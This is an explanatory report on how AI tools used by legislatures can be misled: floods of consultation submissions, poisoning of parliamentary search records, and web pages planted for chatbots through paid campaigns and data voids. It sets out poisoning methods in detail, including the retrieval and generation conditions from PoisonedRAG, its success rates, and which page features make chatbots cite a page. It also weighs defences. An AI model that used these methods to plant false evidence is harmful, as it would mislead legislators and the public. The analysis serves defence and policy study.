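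When 88% of about 23,000 submissions opposed his proposals, David Seymour, the New Zealand minister behind the Regulatory Standards Bill, first blamed "bots", without evidence. He later explained that he meant online campaigns that produce unrepresentative samples (RNZ, 2025). In *Two suggestions for handling a deluge of submissions*, Wilkinson (2025) asked whether it matters that many of the more than 133,000 submissions to the select committee on the bill came from a campaign "playing on whipped up fears".

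The argument is right about what the numbers can prove, but it assumes that somebody has time to read for arguments. In PNNL's *CommentNEPA* (2025), a presentation on US environmental reviews, a government laboratory estimates about five minutes per comment. At that rate, 20,000 emails would take

20,000 × 5 / 60 ≈ 1,667 hours,

or about 42 working weeks for one person. A flood can therefore keep staff from the one submission with new evidence, even if they give its volume no weight.

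Agencies turn to AI to save this time, and many of the tools produce counts. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses one to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule, and the Department of Transportation uses another to detect sentiment, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026). When a dashboard shows 56% against 31%, those figures are easier to quote than the commenters' reasons. Washington's Republicans quoted sign-in totals as evidence of public opposition, although no AI tool produced those totals.

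The number of letters used to be somewhat informative because writing them took effort. Cabaldon told Planning Magazine that this effort helped officials judge what mattered to people, and that AI can reduce it to zero. A legislature could have its tools list arguments without counting them. This would remove much of the reward for sending 600 letters, though a campaign could still create apparent themes. It would also hide when thousands of real people object to a bill, which a committee has good reason to want to know.

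Distrust of mass submissions also gives politicians an excuse to dismiss genuine opposition. Many of the New Zealand submissions were based on templates, and the Ministry for Regulation (2025) released examples, including one by a retired professor and one from the Labour Party's website. People who copy a template still hold the opinion it expresses. David Wilson, Clerk of the House, said in a radio interview that his staff had seen no bots making submissions to Parliament (*Dr David Wilson*, 2025).

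### Could foreign states flood a consultation?

A foreign government could pay for the same kind of campaign, but it would have to attribute the letters falsely, because legislators would discount letters that openly came from abroad. A hostile state could benefit even if the campaign were exposed, because exposure could cast doubt on genuine submissions. Berg said the false entries in Washington had "called into question every sign in on this bill".

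Evidence of foreign interference in consultations is thin so far. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that a cluster of ChatGPT accounts originating in China had written English-language posts blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026). The posts were written for social media and might have encouraged real residents to object, but the report does not describe the accounts answering consultations. In the net neutrality case, FCC chairman Ajit Pai said in 2018 that about half a million comments had come from Russian email addresses. Anyone can type a false address into a form, so this does not show that the Russian government or anyone in Russia sent them.

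## Poisoned documents in a legislature's searchable records

A false document in a parliament's searchable records can affect an AI tool's answers for years, because the tool may retrieve it whenever somebody asks about its subject, while a false letter mostly affects one consultation. Planting such a document is data poisoning in the wider sense, which covers the texts a system searches as well as those it trains on.

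A document can poison a legislature's records through false information alone, and a filter that looks for hidden commands would miss it. Suppose the trade association in the pesticide inquiry claims in a report that a ban would cut rapeseed yields by 40%, although the loss in field trials was 8%. The committee publishes the report with the rest of its evidence. Two years later, a researcher working on a different bill asks the parliament's search assistant how the ban would affect yields. The assistant answers 40% and gives a working link to the committee's website.

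### What a planted text has to achieve

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions for this to work. They write D for the collection and Q for the user's question. A RAG system scores each text T in the collection by how similar its embedding is to the question's:

S(Q, T) = Sim(f(Q), g(T)).

Here f embeds questions, g embeds texts, and Sim measures how close two embeddings are, for example by cosine similarity. The k highest-scoring texts form the set E(Q; D), and the model answers from the question and that set.

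An attacker who wants the answer R adds a set of planted texts, Γ, to the collection. Each planted text P should meet both conditions:

- **Retrieval:** P belongs to E(Q; D ∪ Γ), so the search ranks it among the k texts closest to the question.
- **Generation:** the model answers R when P is the only text it has to work from. Zou and colleagues reason that a text which convinces the model alone is more likely to convince it in company.

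The search will rank a text highly if it only repeats the question, but such a text gives the model no answer to pass on. In one test the search retrieved every such text, but the model gave the attacker's answer only 3% of the time.

For their main experiment, Zou and colleagues used three public collections. For each, they picked 100 questions with short factual answers, such as who runs a company, and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to every question. They then planted five texts per question in the collection. The simulated attacker could not read the collection or try out any part of the system. The table gives the results with PaLM 2, a Google model of the time. The last column covers texts that state the wrong answer but have nothing added to help the search find them.

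| Collection | Genuine texts | Success, texts built for both conditions | Success, plain false texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2,681,468 | 97% | 69% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5,233,329 | 99% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO (web pages) | 8,841,823 | 91% | 57% |

Five texts make up about 0.0002% of the smallest collection. The collections' size gave little protection because the search returns only the few texts closest to the question. When the attacker also had full access to the search model, the success rates were 97%, 94% and 90%, so a parliament would gain little by hiding which search software it uses.

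The plain false texts most closely resemble the association's report. They worked more than half the time in every collection, which suggests that someone with no technical skill could poison a record by submitting a false document on the right subject.

### Do the success rates hold?

The 97% success rate comes from a set-up that favoured the attacker. The system retrieved five texts per question and the attacker had planted five, so on average 4.8 of the five texts in the prompt were false. When Zou and colleagues made the system retrieve more than five, the success rate fell. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) states that the attack works only when the system retrieves more planted texts than texts with the correct answer. The paper proposes its own attack, CorruptRAG, which is intended to be more practical.

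Planted texts can more easily outnumber genuine ones on subjects that the records rarely cover. A parliament's records may hold hundreds of passages about the minimum wage but only two about how one pesticide affects rapeseed. Five planted texts would make up most of the passages about the pesticide, but only a small share of those about the minimum wage. Lobbyists often care most about narrow technical points, where genuine passages are scarce.

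Many working systems add two steps to the basic design. Chunking cuts long documents into passages before the system indexes them, and the writer of a document does not control where the cuts fall. Reranking uses a second, slower model to compare each passage with the question and reorder the list. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) found that existing attacks "degrade severely" after these steps. A cut might, for example, separate the words that attract the search from the false claim. The paper also presents an attack designed for both steps, which succeeded substantially more often across different datasets, search models and LLMs. Chunking and reranking therefore weaken attacks that ignore them, but should not count as a defence against an attacker who adapts.

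Newer models were not clearly more resistant to these attacks than an older one. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) ran 15 attack scenarios against five models. The attacks succeeded in 93.3% of scenarios with Meta's Llama 4, 60% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 46.7% with GPT-5.3. They also succeeded in roughly half with GPT-4o, the much older model behind Parlex. The sample is small, however. GPT-5.3's figure represents seven scenarios out of 15, and a 95% confidence interval around it would run from roughly 25% to 70%.

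Claude did much better on another measure in the same study, with only one of its 15 scenarios (6.7%) ending in what the paper counts as a safety violation. The 60% is probably more relevant to a legislature, because safety training can teach a model not to pass on dangerous material, but a wrong figure for crop yields isn't dangerous in that sense. The paper also concludes that open models are far more susceptible than commercial ones, which is a lot to infer from Llama 4 alone. Even so, a parliament that runs an open model on its own machines for privacy, as the European Parliament plans to, has good reason to test it for this weakness.

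Results also varied between collections. One attack in *Semantic Chameleon* splits its content between two documents and works only if both reach the prompt. In a collection about computer security, the search retrieved both documents together 44.4% of the time, and the attack succeeded in 11.1% of cases. Planted texts failed in all three attempts when reused unchanged in another collection, but succeeded in all three when adjusted to it. Three attempts are weak evidence, but like the chunking result, they suggest that attacks transfer poorly and that attackers who can study the target do much better.

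All these figures are laboratory results, and Zou and colleagues tested only questions with one short answer. Legislative staff often ask broader questions, such as what objections witnesses raised. A planted text might add a false point to a long answer without changing the rest. A success rate based on matching a short answer would not measure that.

### Who can write to each part of the record

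Poisoning requires a way to get text into the collection. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that someone could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. No single figure like this applies to a legislature's records, because some parts change only by a vote and others accept text from anyone.

| Part of the corpus | Who adds text | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Statutes | The legislature, by passing a law | A majority, or a break-in at the publisher |
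| Debates and written questions | Members | A member willing to say it in public |
| Transcripts of committee hearings | Members and witnesses | An invitation to give evidence |
| Committee reports | Members and committee staff | A claim the committee chooses to repeat |
| Research papers by parliamentary staff | Staff researchers | A study that the researchers find and trust |
| Submissions | Anyone whose submission the committee accepts | A relevant document, sent before the deadline |
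| Correspondence and shared files | Anyone who writes to an office | An email address |

Australia is an example of an open submissions process. A select committee of the Australian Senate (2026) investigating misinformation about climate change and energy accepted and published 243 submissions. It posted all the public submissions in full on its website, along with transcripts of its hearings. On the page of another inquiry, the Parliament of Australia invites individuals and organisations to send in opinions and proposals, and visitors can download several submissions at once.

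This openness makes the retrieval condition easy to meet. A committee publishes terms of reference, the list of matters it will examine. The Senate committee's list included who finances misinformation and how common it is for campaigns to imitate grassroots support ("astroturfing"). A submission that answers such points one by one needs no special technique to have embeddings close to those of the questions staff are likely to ask later. Anyone can also copy and study a published collection, which gives outsiders the kind of knowledge that mattered in *Semantic Chameleon*.

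Publication then gives the text more authority, because the submission gets an address on the parliament's website and the committee may repeat its claims. The Senate committee's report repeats a survey finding from a university research centre's submission and cites the submission only in a footnote. The finding may well be correct, but chunking can separate a claim from its footnote, and a search tool would then present a submitter's claim as the committee's own. An outsider's text can therefore move from the submissions row of the table to the committee reports row without anyone doing anything improper.

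Hearing transcripts have a similar weakness. They look like the official record of debates, and a system may store the two together, but much of their text is witnesses' statements. A parliament that treats everything in Hansard as members' words would misattribute those statements.

An intruder or a dishonest employee could bypass these routes and add a file directly to an internal collection. Zou and colleagues mention insiders as a risk to companies' private databases. No published account of a break-in at a parliament describes anyone adding files this way.

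### Invented evidence in Australian inquiries

False evidence has already entered the published record by mistake in Australia. In 2023 a group of academics "unreservedly apologised" to the Senate for a submission to an inquiry into large consulting firms. A professor in the group had used Google's Bard chatbot for research, and it invented allegations against the firms, according to Information Age's *Australian academics caught in generative AI scandal*.

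iTnews' *Parliament published a submission containing AI-drafted 'inaccuracies'* describes what is probably the same case, although the senator it quotes, Richard Colbeck, said the submission had gone to a joint committee of both houses. The committee had published it under parliamentary privilege, the legal protection that covers parliament's proceedings. It came down only after the party it accused objected. Colbeck said that committee staff had limited capacity to check such things, and that the parts written without AI were sound. The clerk of the Senate, Richard Pye, said the contents had "seemed plausible".

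Downie (2026), in *Fake news on everything from whales to wind farms*, writes that some submissions to the 2025–26 inquiry into climate misinformation also contained fake content generated with AI, including references to wind farms and articles that do not exist.

These are confirmed incidents in a legislature, but they were errors, not attempts to poison an AI tool. They show that a false document can pass a committee's ordinary checks and reach its website, which is the access an attacker would need. Detection can also depend heavily on luck. The consulting firms knew at once that the allegations were false and had a strong reason to complain. Nobody is accused when a figure for rapeseed yields is false, so the committee would have to rely on a rival group with its own field data and the time to read the association's annexes.

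Once search tools have copied a poisoned submission, someone must delete its passages from every index as well as take it off the website. Briefings already written from those passages will remain.

Pye hoped that a trial of Microsoft Copilot might lead to a way of flagging AI-written parts of submissions. This could have drawn attention to the academics' submission, but it would not reliably catch poisoning, because people can write false reports without AI. It could also flag accurate submissions that a chatbot helped write. Pye warned against dismissing AI-assisted submissions, since AI can help people who lack the means to write one unaided.

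### Answering from each passage separately

One defence limits how much harm each false passage can do, on the assumption that some will get through. An ordinary RAG system puts all retrieved passages into one prompt, where a single false one can affect the whole answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) proposes RobustRAG, which divides the passages into separate groups and has the model answer from each group alone, so a planted passage can corrupt only its own group's answer. The system then combines the answers.

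The simplest version of the idea has one passage in each group and lets the most common answer win. Let a be the number of passages that lead to the correct answer when there is no attack, and b the number that lead to the most common wrong one. An attacker who gets m planted passages into the top k pushes out m others. In the worst case all m displaced passages were correct and all m planted ones support the same wrong answer. The correct answer still wins if

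a − m > b + m, which means m < (a − b) / 2.

Suppose the assistant retrieves ten passages about the pesticide ban. Seven support a yield loss of 8%, one supports 40% and two do not mention yields. If the association plants two passages, the vote is at worst five to three, and the assistant still answers 8%. If it plants three, the vote could tie at four each, and the guarantee no longer holds.

This guarantee holds however the planted passages are worded, so an adaptive attacker cannot defeat it by rewording them. Few other defences against manipulated text offer this. In practice, votes are harder to count than in the example because a model can express the same answer in many ways. The RobustRAG paper mentions that "Mount Everest" and "Sagarmatha" both correctly name the highest mountain, and it develops two methods for combining free text.

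The guarantee depends on the number of planted passages, which a committee that accepts submissions from everyone cannot control. When nearly all the retrieved texts are false, as in the main experiment by Zou and colleagues, the false answer wins the vote. If the association persuades twenty allied groups to submit the same false figure, a majority vote favours that figure. The parliament could allow each organisation one vote, but that helps only if the organisations are really independent.

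The defence has drawbacks even when nobody attacks. For ten passages, the system must generate ten answers and then combine them, while an ordinary system generates one. It is also less accurate on questions that require several passages together. If one submission gives the loss per hectare and another gives the number of hectares, a model that sees them separately cannot work out the total loss. Voting also suits questions with one right answer, while a clerk often wants to know where witnesses disagree. A system that kept only the majority's answer would leave the minority view out of the summary, even though the minority sometimes has the only good data.

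*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) adapts the approach to web search, where some sources deserve more trust than others. One of its methods links any two documents that contradict each other, then keeps the largest set without contradictions, favouring documents the search ranked higher. Under poisoning, this method generally gave more accurate answers than the other defences tested. It did better when the poisoned document ranked tenth than when it ranked first, as expected given that it favours higher-ranked documents.

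The undefended systems in the same tests behaved less predictably. With 50 documents in the prompt, one model's accuracy was 51% when the poisoned document came first, 28% when it came 25th and 8% when it came last. Another model scored 45%, 61% and 61% with the poisoned document in the same positions. Depending on the model, a poisoned document ranked last in the search results can therefore do more damage than one ranked first, so a parliament should not assume that low-ranked documents are harmless.

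### Looking for suspicious passages

A filter could try to remove poisoned passages before the model reads them. One kind measures perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. For a text of n tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)).

Some early attacks used strings of random characters, which have very high perplexity. But a fluent report with one false number has about the same perplexity as a fluent report without one. Zou and colleagues tested a perplexity filter and, separately, had the system paraphrase the question before searching. Neither was enough to stop their attack.

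*RevPRAG* (2024) looks for signs of poisoning in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. A parliament could use this method on a model it runs on its own servers, but not on ChatGPT or Claude, because the companies that provide them do not give customers access to activations.

Any filter will also flag some genuine texts. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the Natural Questions collection, staff would have to check about 26,800 genuine texts to find five planted ones. At the same error rate, it would wrongly flag two or three of the Senate inquiry's 243 submissions, few enough for a committee to read easily. Filtering therefore makes more sense when a submission arrives than after years of evidence have built up. Staff would still have to read the flagged submissions before excluding any, since an unusual claim may come from a whistle-blower or the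 only expert on the subject.

### Using the parliament's knowledge of its sources

*ReliabilityRAG* treats search rank as a sign of reliability, which is reasonable on the web, where search engines take a site's standing into account. In a system like the one Zou and colleagues describe, rank measures only similarity to the question, and an attacker can influence that by choosing what to write. Provenance, the record of where a document came from, who supplied it and whether anyone has changed it, would be a better basis for weighting. A parliament usually knows who supplied each document and in what capacity.

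The weights are hard to choose. If official papers counted for more than submissions, the tool would favor the government's field trials over the association's 40% figure. But committees take outside evidence partly to find out whether the government is right. If a ministry's paper counted three times as much as a submission, three independent laboratories that contradicted it could only match its weight. An opposition member could reasonably object to such a tool.

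A parliament could avoid some of this problem by keeping laws, debates and official papers in one index, and submissions and correspondence in another. A question about what the law requires would go only to the official index, so a planted submission could not affect the answer. A question about what witnesses argued would go only to the submissions.

For questions that need both kinds of document, the tool could reserve, for example, seven of the ten passages for official texts and three for submissions. At most three of the association's passages could then reach the model, however many documents it planted. If all seven official passages supported 8%, that figure would win a majority vote by at least seven to three. Reserving places would thus set the limit on m that the majority rule lacks.

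This is a calculation, not a test result, and it assumes that the official index covers the subject. If no official paper discusses rapeseed, the seven reserved passages will be about something else, and the association's figure will be the only one available. With only three places for 243 submissions, the tool would also miss much of the genuine evidence. If a committee quoted a claim in its report, the claim would enter the official index with the report unless staff labelled the quoted passage as coming from outside.

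Citations leave the judgement to the reader, but they need to give more than a link. In the pesticide example, the link leads to the parliament's own website, which makes the false figure look more trustworthy. A better citation would name the association, state that the committee published the report without verifying it, and show the sentence that contains the 40%. The researcher would quickly see that the figure comes from one interested party and could look for the field trials before using it. For this to work, the parliament has to attach the source's name and status to every passage when it builds the index, because a label stored only with the original file may be lost when the file is split into passages.

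## Web content planted for the chatbots that staff consult

Legislative staff search the open web through chatbots when they need a figure or a quick account of a dispute. A parliament can label the sources in its own index, but not those on the open web. Anyone who can publish a web page can try to influence the chatbots' answers without sending the legislature anything.

### Two routes from a web page to an answer

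Live search is the faster route. If a staffer asks about a bill introduced last week, the model's training data contain nothing about it. The model writes search queries, software sends them to a search engine, and text from some of the results enters the prompt. This is retrieval-augmented generation with the whole web as the collection. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) distinguish four outcomes for a planted page: the chatbot can cite it (use its content and link to it), use its content without a link, list the link without using the content, or leave it out. Test pages that the researchers put on an established website were in a search index within two days.

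Planted pages reach chatbots more slowly through training data than through live search. Programs called crawlers copy web pages into large archives. A developer filters an archive and trains a model on what remains, and the public gets the model months later. A page can drop out at any of these steps, and its publisher may never find out. If the page does affect an answer, no link shows the reader where the idea came from. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 study by the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, points out that a company can block a propaganda site from live search but would have to retrain a model to remove what it learned from the site.

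Planted web content can reach legislative staff through a chatbot's training data or its web searches. A staffer who turns search off gets only what the model learned in training, which may be out of date. Staff tend to ask about narrow or recent subjects that few people have written about, and their deadlines discourage them from opening the links a chatbot cites.

### Clock Tower X's contract with Israel

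The clearest evidence that a government has paid for this kind of influence is a contract filed under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires people who do political work for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department and file their contracts. In the August 2025 contract, Clock Tower X promised Israel "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", as Responsible Statecraft reported. The firm is run by Brad Parscale, a former manager of Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. The $6 million contract also set a target of 50 million views a month, with most of the content aimed at young adults, so chatbots were only one part of a media campaign.

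Poulson's *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager* reports that a December filing raised the sum to $9 million. By May 2026 the firm had received over $15 million, according to The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (2026). In a June filing, Clock Tower X (2026) attached a schedule of seven monthly payments of $4.5 million each, from April to October, for a total of $31.5 million. Adding the earlier $15 million gives about $46.5 million, which is probably how journalists arrived at the total they reported in July.

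That total is not the amount spent on influencing chatbots. The schedule labels every payment "Digital Advertising". The Intercept found that $6 million of the earlier money went to SparkFire, a company whose AI exchanges text messages with Americans. Almost $5 million went to a political consultant's firm for work that included advertising and polling.

Clock Tower X built a network of websites aimed at chatbots, with names like Paxpoint, Justorium and Fact Signal. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* counts at least 11. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) describes how the firm designed them. Market Brew, a search-modelling company in which Parscale's firm invests, helped build a simulated AI platform and tested which content the platform picked up. Pages with solid sources, a factual tone and tight organisation did best. Market Brew's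 founder, Scott Stouffer, told Axios that nobody can persuade an AI system directly and that a publisher can at most make its facts "eligible" for retrieval.

Parscale confirmed to the Washington Examiner that he was using the sites to influence chatbots but denied running a "foreign influence campaign". He said that his filings disclose everything, that the sites correct false claims spread by Iran, and that getting accurate information into AI systems is "ethical and critical". Every site names Israel as its sponsor, which partly supports his point about disclosure, but the notice is at the bottom of the page. The Intercept observes that a chatbot user would have to ask for sources, open the link and scroll to the bottom to see it.

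Journalists who tested whether chatbots would cite the sites got different results. Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas in wording taken from one of the sites, and the answer cited none of them. The Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite them either. In July 2026, however, Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* reported that Perplexity and Copilot had cited Parscale's sites. When Drop Site's reporters asked whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, answered "Yes" and listed one of the sites, Allyvia, as its top source. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the Israeli sponsor when the reporters asked about the latest news from Paxpoint, but Perplexity and Copilot did not.

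A congressional aide might well ask that question about military cooperation, and Copilot is the chatbot that legislatures have adopted most widely. But a handful of queries can only show that the sites sometimes appear, and Parscale's team declined to give Axios its data. A citation also doesn't prove that the page changed the answer, because Perplexity's answer might have been yes without it. Testing this would require asking the same question many times with and without the page in the search results. None of these reports identifies a legislator or staffer who received an answer based on the sites.

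### The Hanover Institute

In August 2026 Politico revealed a second campaign, summarised in Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza*. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy looks like an American think tank, but an advertising firm called Piro runs it for Israel's state advertising agency. The money comes through Havas, the media company that also pays Clock Tower X. The title of Wullman's (2026) *124 reports in nine days* gives the scale, about 14 reports a day.

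The reports name no authors, and their titles are questions that someone might type into a chatbot. AI appears to have written most of them. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots*, GPTZero, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 11 of the 12 reports it checked with high confidence and the other with moderate confidence.

Piro's filings, unlike Clock Tower X's, do not mention chatbots, so the evidence that it meant to influence them is indirect. 404 Media reported in *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* that the site includes a file meant to help LLMs read it, and that Piro sells a service called "AI Story Optimization". It also found invoices for $900,000 and $100,000. Piro's co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, told Politico that his firm's job was to publish accurate facts with their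 sources and to correct false claims about Israel.

Some of the material may well be accurate, and so pass a fact-checking filter, but still mislead. Hanover Institute's *Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?* (2026) opens by stating that no court has entered a verdict, which answers a question about conduct with the state of court proceedings. The report goes on to discuss arrest warrants and other findings, but a chatbot might repeat only the first sentence. An aide could then mistake the lack of a verdict for a lack of evidence.

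In Politico's tests, ChatGPT and Perplexity cited Hanover reports when answering neutral questions about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism. Politico cautioned that this does not prove that the models had trained on the reports or that the campaign had influenced their answers overall. The institute began publishing on 6 August, so the citations almost certainly came from live search rather than from training data. Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not use Hanover as a source when asked similar questions. Both findings could be right, because search results change from day to day and with small changes in wording.

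Blocking known propaganda sites also offers limited protection against a campaign this fast. A legislature's IT office could now ask its supplier to exclude Hanover, but nobody would have known to do so in the first days after the site launched.

### Selling influence over an aide's search

Piro's service is a form of generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing and placing web content so that chatbots find and cite it. Most buyers want to promote a product, but some sellers now offer GEO to legislative lobbyists and name the staff they hope to reach.

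*Own the AI Answer* (2025), by Quorum, which sells software to advocacy groups, describes a legislative aide asking Perplexity about the local economic impact of a bill called HF-299. If Perplexity cites a coalition's own study, it tells readers, "you control the narrative". Everything-PR's *GEO for Public Affairs* also names congressional staffers as an audience. It claims, without data, that chatbot answers now frame more policy per dollar than three months of meetings with lawmakers. Both pages are advertising, so they are good evidence that generative engine optimization (GEO) is being sold for lobbying, but not that aides rely on the answers or that the service works.

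Guerra and colleagues provide better evidence on which pages chatbots choose. They gave ChatGPT 282 questions that require a web search, then compared the pages it retrieved or cited with pages it passed over. For each page they recorded 15 features, such as whether it contained statistics, and fitted the model

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁X₁ + … + β₁₅X₁₅.

Here P is the probability that ChatGPT retrieves the page, and each X is 1 if the page has that feature and 0 if it does not. Each feature multiplies the odds of retrieval by e raised to the power of its β. Accurate technical terms multiplied the odds by 2.26 and statistics by 2.11. Stuffing a page with search terms, an old trick for ranking high on Google, multiplied the odds by 0.37. These are correlations, and pages with statistics might also be better in ways the model did not measure.

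The results agree with those of Market Brew's simulation. They also make GEO hard to condemn outright, because an honest briefing paper has the same features. A trade association that publishes a sound study of HF-299 under its own name may be giving the aide the only figures available. The aide is worse off if the study is wrong or if the chatbot presents it as independent research.

### The Pravda network and five measurements

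The best-known attempt to reach chatbots with propaganda is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, it began in April 2022 and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The network mostly republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project suspected its real audience was chatbots and called the tactic LLM grooming, which means publishing large volumes of propaganda in the hope that chatbots will retrieve it or developers will train on it. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His talk shows that people close to the Russian state had the idea, but it doesn't prove who runs the network or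 why.

Researchers disagree about how well this works. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's claims a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), an audit in Harvard's Misinformation Review, found much lower figures. The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources* describes a study of Russian state sources in general by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation. The British think tank Demos tested stories from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by the late Wagner mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. Nilsson-Julien reported the Demos results for Euronews in July 2026, in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. DFRLab got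 its main figure by searching an archive that developers use for training, not by questioning chatbots.

| Study | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 chatbots; questions about false claims that the Pravda network had spread | 33% of answers repeated the claims |
| Alyukov and colleagues, tests in April 2025 | 4 chatbots; 13 prompts, each entered 32 times in total (416 answers) | 5% of answers supported the false claim; 8% referred to Pravda sites |
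| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | 4 chatbots; 300 prompts about the war in Ukraine, in five languages | 18% of answers cited sources linked to the Russian state |
| DFRLab, April 2026 | Search of Common Crawl, a public web archive | About 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025 |
| Demos, July 2026 | 5 models; prompts in three languages based on 50 propaganda stories from a sanctioned outlet | 16.6% of answers treated the material as legitimate or endorsed it; 30.9% discussed the topic without revealing that the source was under sanctions; 52% rejected or debunked the claims |

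The percentages measure different things. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted citations of Russian sources, but an answer can cite one and still get the facts right. Alyukov and colleagues distinguished between citing a source and supporting a false claim. They criticise NewsGuard for grouping answers that repeated a claim with answers that identified it as disinformation, and for not publishing all of its prompts.

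The choice of questions also has a large effect. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, neutral prompts led to Russian sources 11% of the time, biased ones 18% and openly manipulative ones 24%. The audit by Alyukov and colleagues shows the effect even more clearly. Three of its 13 prompts were about broad claims that major news outlets had already debunked. The other ten, five of which came from NewsGuard, were about obscure details. All 34 answers that referred to Pravda sites came from the obscure prompts. The rates were therefore

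34 / (10 × 32) ≈ 11% for obscure claims, and 0 / (3 × 32) = 0% for well-known ones.

A different mix of questions alone could have produced any result from 0% to 11% for the same chatbots on the same day. Thirteen prompts are also very few, and repeating each one 32 times does not make up for that.

Nearly all the references to Pravda sites in the audit came from Copilot, which should concern legislatures that have made it their standard tool. Only four of the 34 answers that referenced the sites used them to support a false claim. Of the other 30, only one identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports". Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers, although it produced few if any of the Pravda references. A chatbot can evidently pick up or produce the same falsehoods without the network's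 websites, so repeating them is weak evidence that grooming worked.

Demos deliberately chose lurid stories, including one that Ukraine was processing dead soldiers into meat products. GPT-4.1 Mini cited the fake human rights group as evidence for that story. OpenAI replied that it had retired this model, which only developers could use. Mistral Small 3.2 also repeated one of the group's claims. Mistral distinguished the raw model Demos tested from its finished product, which has more built in. These objections are fair for a staffer who uses ordinary ChatGPT, but weaker for a parliament that builds its own tool from the same kind of raw model. The European Parliament's planned platform includes a version of Mistral Small.

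Carl Miller, who worked on the Demos study, worries that GEO companies are quickly developing skills that hostile states could use. He does not accuse the companies of working for those states.

### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the Pravda references better than grooming does. Data voids are topics on which few reliable sources exist, so a search returns whatever has been published. If a staffer asks about a famous conspiracy theory, the search finds dozens of articles debunking it, but the only page with details of a supposed incident at one named laboratory may be the page where they were invented.

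But the data void and grooming explanations are compatible. A data void explains why a planted page reaches a chatbot's answers, and grooming is one reason the page might be there. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone can create a void on purpose. Their evidence does count against the idea that volume alone changes chatbots' answers on every subject. If a page works only where reliable sources are missing, one page on the right subject could have more effect than a million on subjects that newspapers already cover.

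Guerra and colleagues tested this in an October 2026 study. They invented 56 harmless false claims, checked that ChatGPT could find little or nothing about each, and published a web page for each one. One page explained why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were all red. They then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro in neutral, excited and sceptical tones.

The planted page appeared in 31% of answers, nearly always as a cited source. The rate depended heavily on how easily search engines could find the page. Of the 56 pages, 20 were on an established website and 21 were on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google by hand. These 41 pages appeared in 42.3% of answers. Since

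(41 / 56) × 42.3% ≈ 31%,

they account for essentially all the successes, and the 15 pages that nobody had submitted to a search engine must have appeared almost never. Simply putting a page online is not enough, but submitting it to Google costs nothing.

Sceptical wording and the choice of chatbot each helped only slightly. The study was large enough to rule out big effects, such as halving the odds of success, but not small ones. The chatbots attached a warning to only 26.8% of the planted content they cited or used.

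The 31% counts an answer as a success even if it warned the reader or only listed the link, so it does not measure the share of people a campaign would fool. The questions also contained the invented terms, because the researchers assumed that somebody had already planted the idea in the user's mind. That can happen in a legislature, where lobbyists tell aides about problems the aides had not heard of, and a conscientious aide then looks them up.

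Legislatures also routinely create data voids. A new bill has a number and title that nobody has written about, and an amendment may use a technical term that only one industry knows. Few people will ever study the local economic impact of HF-299, Quorum's example, so a coalition that publishes a study may be the only source a chatbot can find.

The most direct remedy is to publish reliable information before planted content fills the gap. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search companies work with news organisations to do this, but many legislatures have research services that could do it for their own bills. If the service publishes a short, well-sourced briefing on the day a bill is introduced, staff and chatbots can find that instead of planted content. Services won't be able to do this for every amendment, but where no briefing exists, an aide can still open the cited pages and check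 whether they come from more than one organisation, since five links to websites run by the same sponsor count as one source.

### What reaches the training data

DFRLab searched Common Crawl, an archive that many developers draw on, for articles from the English-language Pravda site. The archive held 37 in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release contains about 2 billion items, so even if all 40,000 were in a single release, they would make up only 0.002% of it.

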